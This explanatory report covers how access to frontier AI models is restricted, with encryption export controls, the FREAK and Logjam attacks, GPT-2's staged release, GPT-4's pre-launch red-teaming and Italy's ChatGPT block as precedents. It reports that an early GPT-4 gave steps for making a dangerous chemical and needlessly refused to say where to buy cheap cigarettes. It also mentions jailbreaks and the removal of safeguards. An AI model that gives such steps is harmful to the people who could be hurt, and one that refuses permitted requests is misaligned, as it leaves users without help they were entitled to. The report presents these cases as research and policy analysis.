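# Releasing frontier AI models to allied countries: whether access controls slow or strengthen safety

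## How access to an AI model is given or withheld, and what the arguments are

Access controls are the legal and technical means by which a developer or government decides who may use an AI model, in what form, and from what date. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital's security team can find the same flaws for someone attacking the hospital. For most of the field's history, developers made these decisions alone. In 2026 the United States government began to make some of them, including which foreigners could use the strongest American models and when. Its restrictions applied to people in allied countries as well as rival ones. The closest precedent outside AI is the dispute over American limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s.

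### Weights and hosted access

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model gives good answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's design, or architecture, together make up the entire functioning model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

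With hosted access, the model's weights stay on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. A user types a request into an app, or a customer's program sends one through an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and the model returns an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several levels of hosted access. Some developers offer only an app, some offer an API, and some let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, give more access than hosted ones, and fully open models also come with their training data and code.

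A host keeps a good deal of control over a model after release and can withdraw it within hours. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says a host can monitor use, limit the number of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a customer, investigate abuse, discontinue the model, or update its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The host loses these powers over a downloaded copy. The new holder can strip out the safeguards, compress the model to run on cheaper machines, build it into an agent that acts on its own, and pass it on. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) concluded that releasing weights is irreversible, whereas the developer of a closed model can still restrict or block its use.

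Keeping a model's weights at home does not fully contain its abilities, because a rival can train another model on its answers, a process called distillation, and so reproduce some of those abilities. The rival needs only a great many questions and accounts from which to ask them. Weights that have been released cannot be recalled, which worries a government trying to contain a model but appeals to one that fears losing access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists private local use, adaptation to underserved languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights. An ally that runs its hospitals on downloaded weights, for example, does not have to worry that a foreign provider will cut off the model. Hosted access also gives outside researchers less to work with, a drawback that *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* noted in 2023,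 a few months after ChatGPT's release.

### Five points at which access can stop

A developer usually has a working model well before the public does, and gives it to a small group first and to others later, a practice called staged release.

| Point | Who can use the model | Who decides | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer, within export law | Yes |
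| Pre-release testing | Government testers and other outside examiners | The developer, under voluntary agreements | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Selected companies, agencies and research groups | The developer, since June 2026 sometimes with the US government | Yes |
| General release | Any customer in the countries the developer serves | The developer, unless a government steps in | Yes, while the model is hosted |
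| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | The developer, once | No |

The column on who decides does not show every outside constraint. A company does not fully control even its internal use of a model, because American export law can bar foreign employees from the technology they work on. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever had alarmed the government.

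Pre-release testing in the United States is officially voluntary. The White House finished a framework for it in August 2026 but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *License to model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such a review can be when the government has shown that it will use export controls on a frontier model. The next stage is access for vetted partners, whom the developer used to choose. In late June 2026, however, the Commerce Department named the organisations that could use one Anthropic model without a licence, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. An organisation or country approved to use a frontier model before or instead of the general public is now known as a trusted partner.

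### AISI and CAISI

Two government bodies do much of the testing before release. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. AISI examines leading models before and after launch to see how much they help with cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold, and whether they behave as their developers intend. By its own account, it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI depends on the goodwill of developers, and that nearly all the leading ones answer to another government.

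The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name under which it did most of the work relevant here. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which also contains the bureau that enforces export controls. Its current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

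CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for dangers to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also assesses foreign models and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". Britain's AISI has no such commercial role. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could assess the underlying capabilities. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November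 CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

### How American export control works

An export control is a law that restricts the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The main American rules for items with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

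In these rules, "export" covers any shipment or transmission out of the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, it also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Lawyers call this kind of release a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle reads controlled source code, her employer has exported it to Canada. This can happen without anyone handing over a file. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for university staff, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

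Whether an export needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security normally depends on its destination and its Export Control Classification Number, the code for its entry on the control list. Model weights have no entry of their own, because the Trump administration rescinded the 2025 rule that would have created one. Licence exceptions let a company export a listed item without applying for a licence if it meets set conditions. One of them, ENC, covers encryption. American jurisdiction can still apply after a company uses an exception, because the bureau's rules cover certain products that foreign firms make from encryption items exported under ENC. The regulations do not cover software that its maker has already published widely. This exclusion probably applies to open weights, so the law has the least control over a form of release that cannot be undone.

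The list is slow to change, so in urgent cases the bureau can send an "is informed" letter, confidentially telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, and the bureau does not have to publish a draft rule or collect comments. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that it need not consult other agencies either, S&P Global (2026) reported. The bureau had earlier used these letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain advanced chips to China. In June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic, barring foreign nationals from two of the company's models, and the Commerce Department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

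It is unclear whether the law covers hosted access at all. Giving a model's weights to a foreign person is probably a release, because the weights are the technology itself. But someone who only sends questions to a model never sees its weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies have relied widely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access. Rozenshtein observes that the bill would have been unnecessary if everyone agreed that the bureau already had this authority.

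The government's best reply is that answering a user's questions is a kind of release if enough answers can be used to rebuild the model's ability, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which machines run, even though a patient engineer can work back from object code to source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers one. Rozenshtein raises another theory, under which particular answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions that someone would need to build a cyberweapon. That theory fits a control on dangerous answers better than a ban on every use by every foreigner.

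A rule based on nationality is also hard to obey because few services know their users' citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to business customers, warns that checking who logs in would not be enough. A company would also have to trace every internal tool, automated agent and sales system that passes requests to the model, and find out whether any foreign employees or contractors reach the model through them.

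### What restriction is supposed to achieve

"Safety" in this debate can refer to three outcomes. One is safer models, which are less prone to help with harmful tasks or to act against their developers' intentions. Another is safer infrastructure, meaning banks, hospitals and power grids whose software has fewer flaws for an attacker to use. The third is a longer lead over rivals, usually measured in months. For example, the AI Security Institute found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

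Progress on one of these does not necessarily bring progress on the others. A country can lengthen its lead while its models remain just as easy to misuse. Security teams often want a model with fewer safeguards because safeguards hinder the search for flaws, so a less safe model can help make infrastructure safer. Repairing widely used software also protects rival countries that use it, including their hospitals.

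Supporters of restriction make four claims:

- It denies rivals a capability. If a hostile state's hackers cannot use a model that finds and exploits software flaws, they have to build one, steal one or manage without. With allies the concern is leakage, because each additional country brings more accounts that a rival could buy, borrow or break into.
- It gives defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a capability before attackers have its equal. A software maker with early access can find its own flaws and fix them. How much this is worth depends on who gets in and how fast they work.
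- It buys time to repair safeguards. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, a pause limits the damage while the developer closes the gap.
- It gives a government leverage. A state that can switch a model off can ask for something in return for switching it on, such as stricter testing by the developer or an ally's help in keeping the model from rivals.

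Opponents answer with four of their own, and these weigh most heavily where the people shut out are allies:

- Users turn to substitutes with weaker safeguards. Chinese companies released capable models that anyone could download within days of the June order, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out, and the article concludes that export controls buy "friction and time" but that friction is not safety.
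- The developer loses outside testers. Foreign institutes and researchers find faults that its own staff miss, and they cannot examine a model they cannot reach. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and British access lapsed for 17 days.
- Allies' defences suffer, and the restricting country is exposed along with them, because it shares software and networks with them. An unrepaired flaw in a European supplier's product is a flaw in every American company that uses it. CEPA, a Washington institute that studies transatlantic policy, argues that the June order hurt cyber defenders although its purpose was to stop attackers.
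- Allies build their own systems. A government that has lost access once has reason to pay for models that no foreign ministry can switch off, even if they are worse. The restricting country would then have less say over how those models are tested and guarded, and less leverage the next time.

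## Export controls on encryption and on hacking software

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about fifty years. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War its main buyers were armies and governments, and American law classed it as a munition. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), an exporter needed an individual licence from the State Department, had to name the final customer, and could wait weeks or months for an answer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the decisions. Applications to sell to allies were more likely to be approved but went through the same process.

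By the 1990s ordinary businesses needed encryption too, to protect the payments and private records their computers exchanged. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products that used either of two RSA algorithms would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

### Why the permitted keys were weak

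A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker who tries them one after another will, on average, find the right one halfway through. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and five colleagues estimated what this search would cost. A programmable chip, costing about $400 once mounted on a card, could test 30 million keys a second and find the right one in about five hours on average. If the card ran constantly for three years, each key would cost its owner eight cents. Two French graduate students had already recovered a 40-bit Netscape key in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers.

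Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of finding it, so a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard, takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested 92 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. The table applies the two testing speeds to three key lengths.

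| Key length | Possible keys | Average time, $400 card | Average time, 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5 hours | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 38 years | 4.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^23 years | 6 × 10^19 years |

Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a strong 128-bit key took little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

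The export rules also limited RSA keys to 512 bits, which made them weaker than their length suggests. In the RSA system, a website publishes a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read what others encrypt with it. Mathematicians know factoring methods that are much faster than trying every possible divisor, and they first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this takes about a third of a year on a single processor core, and gives a crude estimate of more than a million years for a 1,024-bit number.

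### What the government gained, and why it gave way

American officials defended the controls on grounds of national security, foreign policy and law enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records their argument that the government should not help encryption spread even if foreigners could buy it elsewhere.

The 40-bit limit made more sense for bulk interception than for reading individual messages. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encrypted messages stand out and can be recorded when few people encrypt, but when many do, even weakly, the recordings pile up faster than anyone can sort them. The NSA therefore gained from anything that kept encryption rare, including slow licensing. Although they opposed the controls, Diffie and Landau judge that the policy prevented widespread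 use of encryption for forty of its fifty years. Their judgement does not cover how much useful intelligence the NSA collected as a result.

The controls also weakened security inside the United States, where no law limited encryption. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for the home market cost extra, and that version had to work with the export version. It also made clear to foreign customers that their version was weaker. Companies therefore had good reason to sell the weaker product everywhere. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one.

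The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add key recovery, which lets the authorities obtain the key. It dropped that condition in 1998. Rules issued in January 2000 allowed companies to export products with keys of any length, after a technical review, to most buyers outside the seven countries that Washington listed as state sponsors of terrorism. The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

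Internet commerce had created a demand for strong encryption that officials could not ignore, and programmers abroad could add it to freely available American software. Allied governments added to the pressure to relax the controls. Reports about ECHELON, an interception network run mainly by the United States and Britain, led many Europeans to conclude that Washington was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union announced an end to encryption export controls among its members and close partners. The Clinton administration followed in July with similar rules for 23 countries.

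### FREAK and Logjam

Software kept supporting the short keys after the law stopped requiring them. Browsers and websites protect their traffic with a protocol called TLS, formerly SSL. When a connection starts, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. To comply with the export rules, the designers of early versions included "export-grade" methods with deliberately weak keys. Nobody needed these after 2000, but many server operators never switched them off, and the code remained in widely used software.

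In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which forces a connection back onto those methods. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe how it works:

1. The attacker gets between a browser and a website, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network, and intercepts the browser's request for an ordinary RSA connection.
2. The attacker asks the website for an export-grade connection instead.
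3. The website sends back a 512-bit key with its genuine signature, and the attacker passes this on to the browser.
4. The browser never asked for an export-grade key and should reject it, but a bug in its software makes it accept.
5. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt the secret that will protect the rest of the session. The attacker, having factored the 512-bit number, recovers the secret and can read or change everything that follows.

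Factoring a key took hours on rented Amazon computers, far longer than a browser will wait. But many servers reused the same temporary key for days, so an attacker could break it beforehand. Most mobile and desktop browsers had the bug.

Beurdouche and colleagues report that more than a quarter of HTTPS servers, which offer encrypted web connections, still supported export-grade RSA. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily and put the share at 26.3% for all HTTPS servers, 36.7% for those with certificates that browsers trust, and 9.6% among the million most popular domain names. A week after the announcement, their list of popular sites still at risk included the domains of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

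FREAK depended on faulty browsers and neglected servers as well as on the export rules. Logjam, an attack that researchers published later in 2015, needed no browser bug. It targets Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to create a shared secret using a large prime number that the server chooses. The server signed its prime but not its choice between the ordinary and export-grade versions of the method. An attacker could therefore request the export-grade version and present the server's 512-bit prime to the browser as an ordinary one.

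Most of the computation needed to break Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and 92% of the popular sites that supported the export-grade method used one of two primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computing on each prime, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They found that 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, or about 45,000 sites. Like the FREAK figures, this measures exposure and is not evidence that anyone stole data. The researchers note that the permitted key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA. After two decades of better methods and faster computers, a university team could break them too.

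The same study suggests that the NSA may not have needed the export rules to keep much of its access. Leaked documents show the agency decrypting traffic from virtual private networks, which companies use to connect their offices securely. Adrian and colleagues argue that the details are consistent with the NSA having broken 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman, a normal strength for commercial encryption at the time, although they acknowledge other explanations. They estimate that $13 million of special hardware could do the preparatory work for one 1,024-bit prime in a year. Breaking a single prime would have exposed traffic on about two-thirds of the virtual private networks they surveyed.

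### The control on intrusion software

The second case concerns tools for breaking into computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive technology to control. Members include the United States, most European countries and Russia. They decide by consensus, and each state applies the lists through its own laws.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added equipment and software for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", and the technology needed to develop it, to their export control list. The controls targeted products that governments buy to spy on people's phones and computers, often called state trojans or spyware, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. Some buyers used such products against journalists and dissidents,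 which gave the member governments a serious reason to act.

Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their own work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it, and explaining that code may also explain how to build intrusion software. The American draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), confirmed the problem by including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" in the controlled technology. It also covered products for testing a network's defences. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada.

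Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's software. The responsible course is to tell the company privately, since publishing the details before a fix is ready would help attackers. But export rules generally don't cover published information, so the private warning is more likely to need a licence than publication. The researcher could also need a licence to discuss the flaw with a British colleague in the same American office. Google told the US Bureau of Industry and Security in 2015 that it might need thousands of licences to let its own staff discuss flaws.

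The bureau tried to soften the rule's effect on allies. It proposed to look favourably on exports to American subsidiaries and commercial partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It expected to issue broad licences, and it asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research. But it also proposed a presumption of denial for anything with "zero-day" capability, meaning the ability to exploit a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. Those are the flaws that defenders most urgently need to share information about. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, said the draft lacked strong and clear protection for research.

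The bureau never finalized the 2015 draft. Most of the evidence of harm is predictions, but Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because Japan's version of the control was difficult to comply with. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means communicating about a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, and cyber incident response means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. Governments can still check that an exporter qualifies, and the control on spyware systems remains. The United States' own version took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

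### How far the cases apply to AI

Encryption was hard to contain because anyone with a copy could make another. In the early 1990s, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called PGP, with keys far longer than export rules allowed. MIT Press printed its source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. Open-weight AI models are hard to contain for the same reason. Control over a hosted model can last longer because no working copy goes abroad. Foreign customers may still switch to another supplier, as buyers of encryption did.

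Hosting also makes a repeat of FREAK less likely. A developer that gives foreign users a weaker model can replace it for everyone on the day the policy changes, without waiting for thousands of server operators to update their machines. But any flaws that a stronger model would have caught remain in the software those users wrote or checked with the weaker model until somebody checks it again.

The motives also differ. Weak foreign encryption was useful to the NSA, so the encryption controls were partly meant to keep other countries insecure. A government that restricts an AI model because it can find software flaws has no such interest in leaving its allies' hospitals and banks exposed. The 2017 amendment is therefore the more useful precedent, because it permits exchanges based on their purpose, regardless of the participants' nationality. The same test would be harder to apply to a model.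 A researcher who reports a flaw to the company that can fix it shows a defensive purpose by choosing that recipient, but a user who asks a model to find the flaw may not yet have told anyone how they will use the answer.

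## Earlier delays and blocks: GPT-2, GPT-4 and ChatGPT in Italy

AI developers held models back for safety reasons years before any government told them to. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. In spring 2023, an Italian regulator's order led OpenAI to block access to ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and released the weights one size at a time: 124 million parameters (roughly, the number of weights) in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, argues that a model flexible enough to help with poetry and programming could also be misused, and that gaps between releases would leave time to study the risks and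 benefits as model size increased.

OpenAI used the delay to do research with four outside institutions, which could examine the full model while the public could not. Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that it could train versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise text from versions of GPT-2 that had been trained further.

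OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this not good enough to use alone. In its August update, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that misclassified 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

The Cornell results made OpenAI more willing to take the last step and release the full model. People gave the 355-million-parameter version's text an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. The full model therefore seemed to add little to the 774-million version, which was already public.

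Other groups could soon build similar models despite the delay. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet published a full-size copy, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. *Release Strategies* also records replications by students. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI developers would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted.

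A staged release can also end before its developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that somebody leaked them after 12 days. It also reports that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

When it released the full GPT-2, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had done so. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been much use to spammers. The second explanation fits better, because OpenAI had also found no misuse of the other three versions, which had been public for between two and nine months. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and expected misuse to become more likely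 as models' writing became more reliable and coherent.

### GPT-4 before its launch

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. During that time it asked more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to make the model misbehave. In one example from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an expert asked an early version how to make a dangerous chemical with kitchen supplies, and it produced the steps and a chemical scheme. OpenAI collected more training data on refusing such requests, and the launch version declined.

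OpenAI also used GPT-4 to help train itself:

1. Engineers assembled prompts that the model should refuse and others that it should answer.
2. The model answered them, and GPT-4, acting as a grader, compared each answer with a rubric that people had written. It sorted the answers into types, such as a proper refusal, an evasive one, or a reply with disallowed content.
3. The training process rewarded the model for refusing the harmful requests and for answering the harmless ones.

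Rewarding good answers mattered because the early version was also sometimes too cautious. It refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version warned about smoking and suggested some shops.

By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. In a test designed to elicit toxic text, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

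GPT-3.5 was a different and less capable model than GPT-4, so these figures are not a before-and-after measure of the seven months, though they are often read as one. Some of the improvement may come from other differences between the two models. The report compares early and later GPT-4 on harmful requests only through single examples, which show that its behaviour changed but not how often.

A truthfulness test, in which a model chooses between facts and appealing falsehoods such as common sayings, gives a cleaner comparison. After its initial training, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. It did much better after further training on human feedback, and since this was the same model, the improvement came from the further training. But that training also made the model's confidence match how often it was right less closely than before, when the match had been close.

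Waiting alone would have achieved none of this. A model's weights do not change on their own, so without further work GPT-4 would have been as likely to explain the chemical synthesis in March as in August. The delay kept the public from using the August version while people worked on it. Because OpenAI hosts the model, it could have launched in August and made the same repairs afterward, but customers would have had a model with weaker safeguards in the meantime. Nobody knows how much harm they would have done with it. The launch version could still be jailbroken, and OpenAI planned to handle this by monitoring use and updating the model quickly.

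### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users.

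The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case, lists the original concerns. OpenAI had not told people that it was using their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and nothing stopped young children from using it. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine demands, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the service could return. The table combines some of these demands.

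| The Garante's demand | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain to the public how it uses personal data in training, and link to the explanation at sign-up | Published a privacy policy covering training and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Added a form for users in Europe, and an opt-out from having their conversations used in training |
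| Let people correct false information about themselves or, if that is impossible, delete it | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Cited "legitimate interest", another basis in EU law |
| Ask users their age | Refused accounts to anyone who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
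| Submit a plan to verify ages by 31 May and start on it by 30 September | Suggested several methods in May, and in September chose an outside company that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie |
| Run an information campaign, agreed with the Garante, by 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview and notices without agreeing them first |

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI reported meeting all seven conditions for its return within 17 days, which shows that the block had given the Garante leverage. The information campaign, due after ChatGPT returned, went less well. The Garante objected strongly to the first version and found the revised plan below its expectations. This one dispute is only limited evidence that a regulator's leverage weakens once it lifts a block.

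The changes gave people more information and control over their data, but did not make the model harder to misuse, and the first age check relied on children giving their real age. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Rome's court of first instance annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case should have passed to Ireland's regulator once OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognised as its EU base (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis PPC Land reported, note that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law.

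### What the block did to Italian programmers

The block was sudden, which made it a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 1,786 programmers in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France, where ChatGPT stayed available. All of them used GitHub, which stores and shares code and records the time of each change. The economists used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days. This method assumes that without the block, programmers in all three countries would have followed the same trend.

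Their main measure was whether a programmer published a release, meaning a version of some software ready for others to install. Programmers who listed an employer or other organisation had about a 2.4% chance of publishing one on a given day. On the first two working days of the block, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, which is the basis for the paper's claim that output fell by around 50%. The economists found no significant difference over the next three working days.

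The 50% figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky made eight estimates for those two days, using four measures of activity for programmers with and without a listed organisation, and only this one was statistically significant. Total activity on GitHub did not clearly change in either group. The result is good evidence that one kind of work was briefly disrupted, but it does little to show that Italian programmers did half as much work overall.

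Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at how Italians got round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Italy appear to be in another country. They used data from other EU countries to estimate how many Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On the first working day, actual searches were 52 points higher than this estimate on Google's 0-to-100 index, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about a tenth, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed.

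Kreitmeir and Raschky think that programmers lost time finding a way around the block and then went back to work. That is plausible, but the data on searches and Tor use cover whole countries, so they cannot show what individual programmers did. The study also did not measure whether anyone's personal data became safer. Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still gave OpenAI the data that the order was meant to protect.

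### Measuring what a delay achieves

To measure the effect of a delay, researchers need a comparison, ideally the same model released in the same period without a delay. GPT-2 and GPT-4 offer no such comparison because OpenAI released each only once. Comparing delayed models with other models would be misleading because developers hold back the ones that worry them most. Those models could cause more harm than the rest even if the delay reduced that harm.

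Releasing a model in some countries before others would give researchers an imperfect comparison group. Suppose a developer gave a model that finds software flaws to Danish hospitals in June and to Norwegian hospitals in September, and researchers counted break-ins over the summer. Any flaw the Danes reported to a software maker would probably get fixed in Norway too, so the two countries would look alike even if early access had prevented many attacks. Serious break-ins are also rare, and victims may not report them. Researchers could more easily count the flaws that defenders repaired during their head start, but they would still have to guess how many of them an attacker would have used.

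A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found mathematical models of how a delayed or region-limited AI release affects safety, but no study that measured the effect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which deals with open weights, models the delay separately for each actor. Withholding a model might delay an attacker by a few weeks, if a similar one is available elsewhere, and a small hospital by a year. In the paper's mathematical model, the value of giving defenders access first depends on whether attackers have a substitute, how many defenders get access, and whether they apply the resulting fixes.

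*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game between a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both of them the new model, while releasing it to defenders first keeps the attacker one generation behind for a while. The benefit depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, so early access to a very capable model may help little if attackers already have one nearly as good. The paper applies this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders first in 2026. It also estimates how many attacks early access would prevent by simulating each release decision 150 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. These estimates are only as reliable as the assumptions about how attackers and defenders behave.

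## The 2025 US rule that ranked countries for access to chips and model weights

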